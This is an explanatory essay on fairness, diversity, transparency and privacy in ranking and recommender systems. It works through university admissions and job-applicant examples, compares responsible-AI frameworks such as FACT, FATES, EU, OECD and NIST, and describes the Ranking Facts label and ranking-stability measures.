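# Responsible data science and responsible AI in ranking and recommendation: fairness, diversity, transparency and privacy

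## How rankings work and how their fairness, diversity and privacy are measured

Responsible data science is a research agenda for building fairness, transparency, privacy and related goals into every stage of working with data. Responsible AI covers the principles, company practices and official frameworks that set similar requirements for AI systems. Both apply to ranking systems, which are software that puts people or things in order, such as job applicants for a recruiter, films for a viewer or news stories for a reader. The order largely determines who gets seen, and therefore who gets the interview, the sale or the audience. Before anyone can ask a ranking to be fair, diverse, transparent and protective of privacy as well as accurate, they have to define those terms for an ordered list and, in most cases, decide how to measure them.

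### From scores to an order

The simplest ranking systems are score-based. A person writes a formula, often a weighted sum of a few attributes, and the software scores each candidate separately and sorts them by score. A university might rank applicants by adding up their school grades and test marks.

In learned ranking, a model estimates the scores from past examples. Developers collect candidates whose merit they know, train the model to reproduce their order from their features, and test it on examples they held back. The model can also learn patterns unrelated to merit. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the field by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), gives a toy example with six applicants as training data, in which, by chance, no woman scores above a man. A model trained on those six may use sex to predict scores, and then rank a man whose true score is 6 above a woman whose true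 score is 8.

A recommender system orders items for one particular user. It uses the person's ratings, views or clicks to estimate a score for each item, then lists the items with the highest estimates (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021, *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*). Large services have for years done this in stages, which *TGR* (2026) calls retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking. The early stages cut a huge catalogue down to a manageable set, and the last one adjusts the order of an already scored list. Re-ranking is a convenient stage for adding a fairness or variety rule because the operator can do so without retraining the model. Language models have begun to replace parts of these systems. At Netflix, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, built a ranker that takes a member's viewing history as text and scores the whole catalogue in a single pass.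 In a large live test, it beat the production system, which depended on thousands of hand-built features.

All of these differ from classification, the task for which researchers first developed most definitions of algorithmic fairness. A bank's model can approve every loan applicant, but a ranking has only one first place, and moving one person up pushes someone else down. Definitions written for classifiers therefore transfer badly. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which deals with software that matches candidates to jobs, adds that recruiters give the top of a shortlist far more attention than the rest, so a yes-or-no record of who made the list omits much of what matters to the people on it.

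Besides those people, users and the operator also have a stake in the ranking. Users want good results near the top. The operator builds and runs the system and has its own aims. Netflix, for example, trains its ranker on business objectives as well as on signs of long-term satisfaction. These roles can overlap, as when a university ranks its applicants for its own use. Stoyanovich and Goodman (2016), in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, would add the public, whose idea of a good school or neighbourhood a ranking may shape. Users can have fairness complaints too. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, separates fairness to users from fairness to items and their makers. The first usually means recommendations of equal quality for, say, different age groups, and the second usually concerns the attention that items and their makers get. Most of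 the measures below concern fairness to items and their makers.

### Utility, and an admissions example

Utility is the value of what a ranking selects. The plain version adds up the scores of the top-k, the first k places. If $Y_i$ is the score of the candidate in place $i$,

$$U^k=\sum_{i=1}^{k} Y_i .$$

This treats the top-k as an unordered set. The other common version counts higher places more, because users are more likely to look there:

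$$U^k_{\text{discounted}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{Y_i}{\log_2(i+1)} .$$

The discount leaves the first item's score unchanged and multiplies the next three scores by about 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. The choice of logarithm base depends on convention and on how well it fits observed behaviour.

Zehlike and colleagues give the example of a university with eight applicants. Each applicant's score is the sum of a school grade average and two test results, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The men are b (14 points), c (12), e (10) and l (6); the women are d (11), f (8), k (7) and o (4). The university will interview the top four in order. Sorting by score selects b, c, d and e, with a plain utility of 14 + 12 + 11 + 10 = 47 and a discounted utility of 14 + 7.6 + 5.5 + 4.3 = 31.4.

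Half the applicants are women, but only one of the four interviews goes to a woman. Suppose the admissions officer wants proportional representation, meaning that a group's share of the top places matches its share of a reference population, here the applicant pool. Two of the four must then be women, and the smallest change that achieves this is to replace e with f. Both men still rank ahead of both women. If interviews happen in ranked order and places may run out, the officer may want the proportion to hold in every prefix of the ranking, so in the first two places as well as the first four, and as closely as possible in prefixes of odd length. Then d must also move ahead of c.

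| Requirement | Top four, in order | Women | Plain utility | Discounted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | b, c, d, e | 1 | 47 | 31.4 |
| Proportional in the top four | b, c, d, f | 2 | 45 | 30.5 |
| Proportional in every prefix | b, d, c, f | 2 | 45 | 30.4 |

Either way, the university gives up about 3 or 4% of its utility. The two adjusted lists have the same plain utility because they contain the same people. The totals also don't show how the loss is distributed. Women's share of the plain utility rises from 11 points to 19 and men's falls from 36 to 26, and nearly all of the burden falls on e, who loses an interview to someone who scored two points lower. The two Black applicants, k and l, stay sixth and seventh in all three orders because the officer's rule covers only sex. Diversity constraints can set minimum numbers for several attributes at once.

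Exact proportions are one of several possible requirements. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum share of the top-k for each group, so that a minority gets some protection and no group dominates the top. The goal is to find the ranking within these limits that is closest to the original, measured by how many pairs of candidates change their relative order. Swapping e and f changes the order of one pair, and the every-prefix version changes the order of two.

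*FA*IR* (2017) is more lenient in another way. Its criterion rejects a ranking only if some prefix has so few protected-group members that the number would be improbable had a weighted coin decided the group for every place. The university's original list would pass, because with a fair coin, four places contain one woman or none 5 times in 16. Short lists rarely provide enough evidence for such a test to reject them, so a pass may not reassure an officer who cares about this year's four interviews.

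### Exposure

Counting how many members of each group appear in a ranking ignores that some places receive more attention than others. *Equity of Attention* (2018) cites evidence that top-ranked documents receive most of the clicks, often regardless of their relevance. Exposure is the attention that an item is expected to receive from its place in a ranking. Researchers often calculate it using the discount from the utility formula, which gives first place 1 unit of exposure, second place 0.63, and lower places progressively less.

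Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers running the search would find that applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the men in places one to three. Their average exposure is then 0.71, and the women's is 0.39. A lead of about 4% in average relevance has become a lead of about 80% in attention. (Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30%, which is roughly the gap between the two averages; as a proportion it comes to about 45%.)

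No single order of six people can give both groups exactly equal exposure here, so Singh and Joachims let the system vary the order from one search to the next. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that applicant $i$ lands in place $j$, and $v_j$ the attention that place $j$ brings. The applicant's exposure is

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_{j} P_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Expected utility and the fairness condition are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so a linear program, a standard optimisation method, can find the probabilities that give the most utility while meeting the condition. A further step splits the resulting table of probabilities into a few ordinary rankings, each with a weight that sets its chance of being drawn, and the system draws one for each search. For the six applicants, two rankings are enough. The fairness guarantee holds on average over many searches, but each employer still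 sees a single ranking with one applicant in first place.

In a version of the example with the same gaps in relevance, requiring equal average exposure lowers discounted utility from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of about 0.4%. The loss is small because the applicants are nearly equal in relevance. Singh and Joachims also try relevance values of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 for the men and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for the women. The condition does not depend on relevance, so it yields the same mix of rankings as before, but the loss rises to a little over a fifth.

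A condition that does take relevance into account requires each group's exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. In the original example, the plain sorted order misses this target by a factor of about 1.75, and correcting it reduces utility less than imposing full equality does. Proportional exposure seems to be the better fit for a case like this one, where a tiny difference in merit turns into a large difference in opportunity. But it depends heavily on the relevance figures. Singh and Joachims assume the true values are known, whereas a working system has only a model's estimates. If those estimates are already too low for women, making exposure proportional to them carries the error into the ranking.

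### Groups and individuals

Proportional representation and equal average exposure are both forms of group fairness, which requires outcomes to be equal in some sense across groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose at hand. A group measure of exposure compares the averages of two groups (0.71 and 0.39 above), while an individual measure compares the exposure of two people.

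A ranking can be fair to groups but unfair to individuals. When Singh and Joachims made exposure proportional to relevance across the sexes, attention still fell steeply from one man to the next, although the men were almost equally relevant. Any fixed order has this effect on people of nearly equal relevance, because first place gets over 50% more attention than second. *Equity of Attention* instead rotates people through the positions over a series of rankings, so that each person's total attention comes to match their relevance. Individual fairness is also difficult to apply because somebody has to decide who counts as similar. Pitoura and colleagues want the measure of similarity to suit the task, since two people may be alike as college applicants but very different as borrowers, and they want it to be public and open to dispute.

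Recommender research has produced many such measures. Some are based only on exposure, such as the Gini index, which measures how unequally exposure is distributed across items. Others, which *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) groups as joint measures, relate exposure to relevance. Rampisela examined many of these measures and found defects that their users had mostly overlooked. Some fail because they divide by zero, and others have a "perfectly fair" score that no real set of recommendations can reach. A fairness score of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of scores possible for that catalogue and list length.

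### Where diversity and fairness part

Whether swapping e for f made the admissions list fairer depends on what one thinks the scores measure. Zehlike and colleagues describe two opposed beliefs. Under "what you see is what you get", test results reflect ability closely, so passing over e for someone with a lower score wrongs him. Under "we are all equal", differences between groups come from unequal schooling or a skewed test, so the swap corrects a faulty measurement. Elsewhere, their survey gives an example of bias that exists in society before any algorithm runs: in 2015, white test-takers averaged 534 points out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, while Black test-takers averaged 428. People holding either belief could accept those figures and still disagree about what they mean. More data of the same kind would not settle the disagreement,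 because the ability behind the scores cannot be observed directly.

The survey therefore separates diversity from fairness. Diversity, in the sense of coverage, means that enough members of each group appear among the top places, which anyone can check by counting. Zehlike and colleagues write that fairness is "never purely technical" and always comes with a set of values and a context. A coverage rule may serve several ideas of fairness, so whoever adopts it still has to say which one they mean.

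Singh and Joachims distinguish fairness from diversity differently. In the search-engine research they build on, diversity is meant to benefit the user. A mixed list is better for someone who types an ambiguous word or has no use for five near-identical results. Fairness is owed to the items themselves, and the system may have to provide it even when that makes the list worse for the user. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of list. In lists of people, diversity tends to mean a count of groups, while in lists of songs or articles it tends to mean variety within the list, which has separate measures.

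A ranking can also meet a head count and still give women less exposure than men. The order b, c, d, f has two women in four places and satisfies the coverage rule exactly, but the two men average 0.82 units of exposure and the two women 0.47. Under the every-prefix order, the averages are 0.75 and 0.53, which are closer but still some way from equal.

### Transparency of method, data and outcome

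Transparency of method means disclosing how the system produces its ranking, either the formula and its weights or the type of model and what it was trained on. Transparency of data means disclosing the data that went into the ranking. Transparency of outcome means that people can understand why the ranking came out as it did. A system can have any one of these without the others, and operators who promise openness often provide only transparency of method.

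If the university published its formula, e could work out that he has 10 points. He would not know whether 10 is a good score, because his rank depends on everyone else's scores. Given the other seven applicants' marks, he could work out that he came fourth. To understand why he has no interview, he would also need to know about the rule on women's representation, and that he would have had an interview without it.

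Stoyanovich and Goodman show that a ranking can mislead even when its formula and data are both public. They imagine a score for American computer science departments that gives a weight of 0.5 to students' results in the GRE, a graduate admissions test, 0.3 to a count of publications and 0.2 to the number of faculty. The GRE results hardly affect the ranking because the departments' averages are so close, mostly between 772 and 800, yet a reader of the formula would expect them to dominate. Size has the lowest weight but distinguishes the top departments. Departments range from 14 faculty members to 122, and big ones also publish more, so size in effect counts twice. The formula alone could not have revealed this, because the effect also depends on the data. Stoyanovich and Howe, in *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, accordingly hold that transparency about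 algorithms is unattainable without transparency about data.

With a learned ranker, even the method is hard to explain. A language model that ranks films from viewing histories does not use a short formula, and its developers could release all its parameters without helping a film-maker understand why a film is ranked 400th.

### Differential privacy

Explaining e's place in full means showing him other people's marks, so transparency conflicts with privacy. Measuring fairness does too, because computing the group measures above requires knowing or guessing who is a woman and who is Black. Recommenders hold even more sensitive data. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, mention searches about medical symptoms and clicks on pages about addiction counselling.

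Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an operator releases. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a paper from 2006, define it for a procedure $M$ that involves some randomness. Take any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that are identical except that one of them includes one additional person. For every set $S$ of possible outputs,

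$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

The procedure must therefore be almost as likely to release any given output without that person's data as with it. The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. They can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and about 22,000 when it is 10.

The usual way to meet the condition is to add random noise. Suppose the university wants to publish the number of women who applied. One person can change that count by at most 1, which Dwork and colleagues call the sensitivity of the query. The average size of the noise must equal the sensitivity divided by epsilon, so the published count is off by about 1 on average when epsilon is 1, and by about 10 when epsilon is 0.1. An error of 10 makes a count of eight applicants useless but hardly matters for a count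 of eight thousand. The noise therefore distorts the figures for small groups most, and these are often the groups that matter most in a fairness audit.

Dwork and colleagues treat the choice of epsilon as a policy question, and there is still no agreed value. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) gave common values from 0.001 to 20, though one thought anything above 10 was basically no privacy. The values used in actual releases also vary widely. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists 2.64 for Google's daily reports on movement during the Covid-19 pandemic and 17.14 for a file on persons from the 2020 US census. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose first deciding how sure an adversary may become of something sensitive, then converting that limit into an epsilon.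 For example, an adversary who starts out 50% sure that someone's record is in the data can become at most 52% sure if epsilon is 0.1, and 73% sure if it is 1. If epsilon is 10, the limit is above 99.99%.

The privacy guarantee depends on more than epsilon, as *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) stresses. It also depends on whether the limit covers everything a person ever did on a service or only one day of activity. Another factor is whether a trusted operator collects the true data and adds noise on release (the central model) or each person's device adds noise before sending anything (the local model).

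Differential privacy also protects less than the word "privacy" suggests. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an adversary who knows that Alice smokes learns from a differentially private study that smoking is associated with lung disease, and concludes that she is at high risk. Differential privacy allows this inference because the study would have supported the same conclusion without Alice's data. A recommender with the same protection could likewise infer a user's illness from habits the user shares with other people.

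An exact ranking of named people cannot satisfy differential privacy at any epsilon. If e is removed from the data, a list with e in fourth place becomes impossible, so no finite factor can relate the probabilities of that list with and without e's data. An operator can apply differential privacy to the statistics it publishes about a ranking, or to the model it trains on people's histories, but e's place in the list needs some other protection.

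## What the two agendas ask, and how they combine their goals

An operator who can measure fairness and privacy still has to decide which goals to pursue and what to do when two of them conflict. University researchers began publishing lists of goals for responsible data science around 2015, and governments and international bodies have published similar lists for AI since 2019. The lists use much the same terms, but they differ in what they include and in who makes the difficult choices.

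### FACT: four questions from the Netherlands

Between 2015 and 2017, leading Dutch data science groups worked together in an initiative called Responsible Data Science, led by the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst. He writes in *Responsible Data Science in a Dynamic World* that the aim was to show that data science can be "responsible by design". In *Responsible Data Science*, van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2017) set out the initiative's four questions, which concern fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency (FACT): how data scientists can avoid unfair conclusions, even true ones; how they can guarantee a level of accuracy; how they can answer questions without revealing secrets; and how they can explain an answer so clearly that nobody can dispute it.

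The fairness question implies a conflict, because a conclusion may be true and still unfair to act on. In a longer paper, also called *Responsible Data Science*, van der Aalst (2017) gives the example of a car insurer that rejects more men than women. If it rejected fewer men, it would treat the sexes more equally, but it might have to pay more claims. Deleting sex from the data would not stop the discrimination, because other variables correlate with sex, so the insurer has to use information about sex to stop discriminating.

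The accuracy question is mainly about patterns that arise by chance. Van der Aalst imagines a Dutch agency that looks for terrorists by searching for pairs of people who were in the same hotel on two different days. Even if all 18 million citizens visited hotels at random, about once every 100 days, the agency would find some 250,000 such coincidences in a thousand days of records. A company that trains a ranker on hundreds of features and a few dozen past hires also risks mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

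Confidentiality is broader than personal privacy, since a company may also want to hide its sales volumes. It is easy to breach by accident. For example, if a hospital has only one male surgeon aged 40 to 45, any average it publishes for that group reveals his individual value.

On transparency, van der Aalst compares three systems that reject an application from a man called John. The first gives no reason, the second uses a visible decision tree, and the third adds the explanation that John is a man over 50. The third is the most transparent, but it also discriminates openly by age and sex. An operator who pursued transparency alone could still accept it.

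### Data, Responsibly, and the case for starting earlier

A second group formed around the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich. *Data, Responsibly* (Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau, 2016), a tutorial for database researchers, organised the field under fairness, diversity, transparency and neutrality. Neutrality includes the demand that big internet platforms not favour their own services.

The list soon changed. A 2017 talk added data protection as a fifth item. By 2019, Stoyanovich's biography in *The Responsibility Challenge for Data* (Jagadish, Bonchi and colleagues, 2019) listed fairness, diversity, transparency and data protection, but not neutrality. *TransFAT* (Stoyanovich, 2019), from the same summer, lists those four plus accountability. The Dutch list also varies, so the acronyms make the lists look more settled than they are. The heading of TU Eindhoven's *Responsible Data Science*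 page has accuracy where the text below it has accountability.

The 2017 talk presented *Fides* (Stoyanovich, Howe and colleagues, 2017), which proposed a platform for managing responsibility through the whole life of the data, from acquisition and curation through sharing and ranking to the final analysis. Earlier research had mostly examined particular algorithms and their outputs. The paper's example was services for homeless people in cities. Its abstract links each goal to a problem that arises early on: bias in the source data that goes unnoticed (fairness), spurious correlations that produce results nobody can reproduce (accountability), and assumptions made while preparing the data that invisibly affect decisions (transparency). The platform would encourage good practice and in some cases enforce it.

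Early stages such as data cleaning can affect a ranking. *Responsible Data Management* (Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish, 2020) describes a form on which women leave the box for sex blank more often than men do, and software that fills each blank with the most common answer. If 50 women and 50 men apply for a job, and 10 of the women and 2 of the men leave the box blank, 40 women and 48 men have answered. The software therefore records all twelve blanks as men, and the employer sees 40 women and 60 men. A rule of proportional representation for the top ten will then require four women instead of five, and the developers could implement it perfectly without noticing the error.

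### FATES and the official frameworks

Jeannette Wing, director of Columbia University's Data Science Institute, proposed FATES, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics, and safety and security. The first three come from a series of workshops that began in 2014. A Microsoft research group added ethics, and Wing added safety and security. Wing puts privacy under ethics, along with dilemmas that have no right answer, such as whom a self-driving car should hit. Wing also says the six properties overlap and may not cover everything.

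The official frameworks are broader and cover AI systems of every kind. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines were voluntary, and the EU's binding law on AI came later. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in 2019. Its 2024 update added fairness and privacy to the title of the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.

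The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent 18 months drawing up a voluntary framework with more than 240 organisations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The first version lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

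That version is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The most obvious candidate for removal is the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, listed in arc42's summary, *NIST AI RMF*. The future of the fairness characteristic is harder to predict.

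The table compares the lists by their headings. "Within" means that a goal appears under some other heading.

| List | Fairness | Accuracy | Diversity | Transparency | Privacy | Accountability | Also named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | yes | yes | no | yes | within confidentiality | within transparency | – |
| Data, Responsibly (2016) | yes | no | yes | yes | no heading | within transparency | neutrality |
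| Data, Responsibly (2019 biography) | yes | no | yes | yes | as data protection | no | – |
| FATES | yes | no | no | yes | within ethics | yes | ethics, safety, security |
| EU expert group (2019) | joined with diversity | within robustness | joined with fairness | yes | yes | yes | human oversight, well-being |
| OECD (2024) | within human rights | no | within human rights | yes | within human rights | yes | robustness, security, safety, well-being |
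| NIST (2023) | yes | within validity | workforce only | joined with accountability | yes | joined with transparency | safety, security, explainability |

Only fairness and transparency appear in every row. Diversity appears in five, but its meaning varies. The 2016 tutorial is partly about variety within a list of results. The EU group is mainly concerned with accessibility and with involving a wide range of people in design. NIST's category concerns staff, and the OECD includes diversity among the values that those who build and run AI should respect. The diversity provisions in these three official frameworks do not require variety within a list of recommendations.

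### What the goals require of a ranking

Accuracy in a ranking means that the order implies no more precision than the scores support. Van der Aalst points out that an average of 35.4 is solid if the likely range is 35.3 to 35.6, but a wild guess if it is 15.3 to 55.6. In the admissions example, d has 11 points and e has 10. If either could easily gain or lose a point on another day, the university has little basis for placing d above e. Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest showing such candidates as tied, varying their order at random, or plotting the scores so readers can see how close they are.

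Fairness requires the operator to choose a criterion and then change the system until it meets it. The change can be small. In an example from the same paper, a manager scores applicants by giving equal weight to experience and college grades, and the resulting order fails the chosen test. Software then looks for the nearest weights that pass, which might be 0.55 and 0.45. The manager still has a simple formula, but the fairness test is now part of the reason for its weights.

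Diversity matters most when sorting by a single attribute produces a monotonous list. In an example from the 2016 tutorial, a dating site user searches for women aged 40 or younger with some college education and sorts them by income. The first thousand or so results are all 40-year-olds with an MBA and an income of $150,000, and a 27-year-old who earns $80,000 appears more than ten thousand places further down. This ranking suits neither the user nor most of the women. One remedy is to group similar profiles and show the best of each group. Stoyanovich and colleagues report that users then saw and liked a wider range of people.

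In *A roadmap for research in responsible data science*, Bloem, Inel and Rieswijk ask operators of recommender systems not to create inequity among the people who make the content, and not to optimise for engagement alone. They also want research on how people's consumption changes when recommendations become more varied. Without this research, an operator knows that the recommendations are more varied, but not whether anyone reads or hears anything different.

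Stoyanovich says transparency should tell people how they could improve their result as well as why they got it. Where a full explanation would expose other people's data, as it would for e, Stoyanovich proposes publishing statistical summaries or synthetic data (artificial records that reproduce some features of the real ones). Operators should also publish how they collected and prepared the data, even for simple scoring systems such as a questionnaire that cities use to decide which homeless people get help first.

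Privacy limits what an operator may collect, infer and reveal. This directly affects recommender systems because they work by learning about individuals. Van der Aalst notes that personalisation often conflicts with both confidentiality and fairness.

Accountability requires someone to answer for the result, but that person can be hard to identify. A research tool called AdFisher simulated job seekers who differed only in sex. In one experiment, Google showed the male group ads for a career coaching service for highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times and the female group 318 times. A second experiment found a similar trend that was not statistically significant. Columbia University's account of FATES repeats possible explanations from AdFisher's makers. The advertiser may have targeted men, or Google may have programmed the difference. Google's system may have learned that men click on such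 ads more often, or other advertisers may have outbid this one to reach women. An accountable operator has to keep enough records to distinguish these causes.

The researchers also used the tool to test what Google disclosed to users. In another experiment, they simulated an interest in substance abuse. The ads changed, and some now offered rehabilitation, but the page where Google showed users their ad settings stayed the same. In a third experiment, removing dating from the listed interests stopped the dating ads. A settings page can therefore give people real control over some things while omitting an inference they would want to know about.

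Neutrality would stop a shopping site from moving its own products up the results. In hiring, the EU group's human oversight requirement would mean that recruiters can depart from a suggested shortlist and have the time and information to do so.

### Who decides when goals conflict

Van der Aalst draws two of the conflicts as curves. Along one, fairness rises as accuracy falls, and along the other, confidentiality rises as the data become less useful. On each graph, he marks the corner where both goals are fully met as impossible and a point on the curve as a "possible compromise". He does not say who should choose that point, but his other writings suggest that much of the choice would fall to designers. He, Bichler and Heinzl want designers to consider the four questions while drawing up a system's requirements. He has little faith in legislation, and called the EU's data protection regulation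 half-hearted.

The 2016 tutorial instead argues that users and regulators should set the standards, because companies may not feel compelled to act responsibly. As evidence that users have power, it cites Instagram, which claimed broad commercial rights over people's photos in 2012 and backed down under pressure. But it also says that users need educating and that governments lack competence and agility, so setting the standards would demand a lot of both.

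By 2020 Stoyanovich and colleagues had divided the work among society, researchers and software. Society has to decide whether the world the data describe is as it should be, since data alone cannot settle that question. Researchers can work out which trade-offs are feasible. Software should then "expose the knobs" to people, for example as explicit fairness constraints, and a person always remains accountable for the decision. This division seems sensible, although it depends on a consensus about values that society may never reach.

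The official frameworks mostly leave decisions about trade-offs to whoever builds or runs the system, but their expectations differ. The EU expert group, the most demanding, wants operators to acknowledge a trade-off openly, assess the risk to fundamental rights, and document the reasons for their choice. If operators can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form.

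NIST treats trade-offs as normal, and gives the example that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects fairness. It says that analysis can reveal a trade-off without settling it, and asks organisations to resolve it in a transparent and justifiable way. The OECD presents its principles as complementary and to be considered as a whole, but acknowledges in its explanatory notes that making a system explainable may reduce accuracy, privacy or security.

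None of this gives much power to the people in the ranking. The university could follow NIST's advice fully and publish a careful justification without ever asking e what he thinks. The EU group recommends consulting the people a system affects, and Bloem and colleagues want representatives of those people involved at every stage, but in both cases the operator can listen and then do as it planned.

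### The checklist objection

An operator can tick "fair" on a list of principles without saying which definition it has met, which hides a choice of values. Wing notes that researchers have proved that two reasonable definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied together. UC Davis DataLab's teaching page *The FACT of Data Science* warns that the four FACT areas are not the only factors and do not by themselves determine which contexts matter. Some critics go further and dismiss any attempt to build ethics into automated decisions as fairwashing, meaning that it hides discrimination and makes it look legitimate.

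The British school grades of 2020 show how ticking "fairness" on a checklist can mislead. According to Bloem and colleagues, the government used a statistical model because grades predicted by teachers alone might be biased. The model kept the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, partly by using each school's past results. As a result, strong pupils at weak schools received lower grades, while average pupils at better schools were treated leniently. The government eventually abandoned the grades. An official could have ticked "fairness" in good faith because the model dealt with one known source of bias, and a list that said only "fairness" would not have required the official to consider strong pupils at weak schools.

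Bloem and colleagues still see a use for simple checklists early in a project, when it is easy to change course. They also want agreed criteria that computers can apply, but they admit that the more honest approaches to fairness, which consider the wider consequences of an intervention, are much harder to formalise. So the items that are easiest to check may well leave out those consequences.

The best defence of the lists is that naming several goals together reveals conflicts that are easy to miss when each goal is considered alone. John's rejection looks exemplary if judged only on transparency, but not if fairness is considered too. Stoyanovich's group found that diversity constraints can lead a selector to pass over the best candidates within some groups, which head counts alone would not show.

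An operator that only lists its goals may never find the conflicts between them. Wing named six goals and wrote mostly about how they help each other. For example, transparency can make systems safer, and accountability can make them fairer. In the other cases, conflicts became visible because someone had turned two goals into definite requirements and applied both to the same decision.

The defence also works only for goals that are on the list. FACT would prompt the university to ask whether its marks are accurate enough to separate d from e, but not whether the four people it interviews are a varied group. The 2019 version of Data, Responsibly would prompt the second question but not the first. NIST's revision matters for the same reason, even though its framework is voluntary. An organisation that uses the framework to decide what to examine is less likely to examine something NIST has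 removed from it.

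## A label for rankings: one display for several goals

One way to keep several goals in view is to measure each on the same ranking and show the results side by side. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presented Ranking Facts, a web tool that does this for score-based rankings. The idea comes from food packaging, where manufacturers list the contents because shoppers cannot test them. Most earlier tools helped outsiders investigate an algorithm after the fact, but Yang and colleagues wanted the producer of a ranking to do that work.

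The user loads a table of candidates, chooses attributes and weights for the formula, and picks a sensitive attribute with two values, such as sex. The tool then produces the ranking and its label. It does not adjust the order, so the label does not reduce the ranking's utility, but any problem the label reveals remains until somebody changes the formula.

### Recipe, Ingredients and Diversity

The main example ranks American computer science departments, using their publication counts, faculty sizes, regions and average scores on the GRE admissions test. The Recipe panel lists the attributes in the formula with their weights, which represent what the designer meant to reward. The Ingredients panel lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, whether or not the formula uses them.

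GRE scores appear in the Recipe but not among the Ingredients. The detailed view shows that their range and median are almost the same in the top ten as in the whole list. Stoyanovich and Goodman had found the same weakness by hand in a formula they invented, and the label shows it for any formula a user enters. The Ingredients panel shows only associations, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of publications.

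The Diversity panel uses pie charts to compare the top ten with the full list by region and by department size. Only large departments reach the top ten, so a student who wants a small department can see that the top of this ranking is no use to them. That would not have been obvious from the formula or the order. The panel shows the proportions without assessing whether they are fair. The Fairness panel does test for fairness, treating large and small departments separately as protected groups. Castillo notes in *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking* that diversity also treats all groups alike, whereas fairness is mainly concerned with disadvantaged groups.

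### Stability

A ranking is stable if small changes in the weights or data barely change the order. Suppose department A scores (9, 5) on two attributes and department B scores (5, 8.8). At equal weights, A leads by 7.0 to 6.9. If the publisher changes the weights to 0.48 and 0.52, B leads by 6.98 to 6.92. The two tie when the first weight is about 0.487. Few publishers could justify choosing 0.50 over 0.48, so there is little reason to rank A above B.

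The label's Stability panel fits a straight line to the scores in rank order and reports its slope, for the top ten and for the whole list. In the example, a slope of 0.25 or less counts as unstable, because neighbours with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. The slope is quick to compute but crude. A third department, C, with scores of (8.9, 4.9), would trail A by 0.1, just as B does at equal weights, but no choice of weights could put C ahead, because A is better on both attributes. The slope does not reflect this difference between B and C. It also depends on the units, so multiplying every score by ten makes it ten times steeper without changing the ranking.

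Four of the label's makers soon had a better measure. Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, define the stability of an order $r$ as the share of all possible weightings that produce it:

$$S(r)=\frac{\text{vol}(R(r))}{\text{vol}(U)},$$

where $R(r)$ is the set of weightings that give the order $r$ and $U$ is the set of all weightings. With only A and B in the list, the order A, B has a stability of 0.52. A publisher can also restrict $U$ to weightings it would consider reasonable. If the first weight must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, A leads in 63% of cases.

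Longer lists have far more possible orders. CSMetrics ranks computer science institutions by a mix of their existing and predicted citations. Asudeh and colleagues found that the top 100 departments can appear in 336 different orders as the weight on existing citations goes from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0.3, Cornell comes 11th, just outside the top ten, and that exact order covers only 0.3% of the range. The most stable order covers 2% and puts Cornell 10th, but it requires a weight of 0.608, which puts much more emphasis on existing citations. Cornell could fairly ask why the publisher chose 0.3. When an order covers little of the range, it can be a sign that someone picked the weights to get a particular result, although with 336 possible orders almost any choice of weight will give a low percentage.

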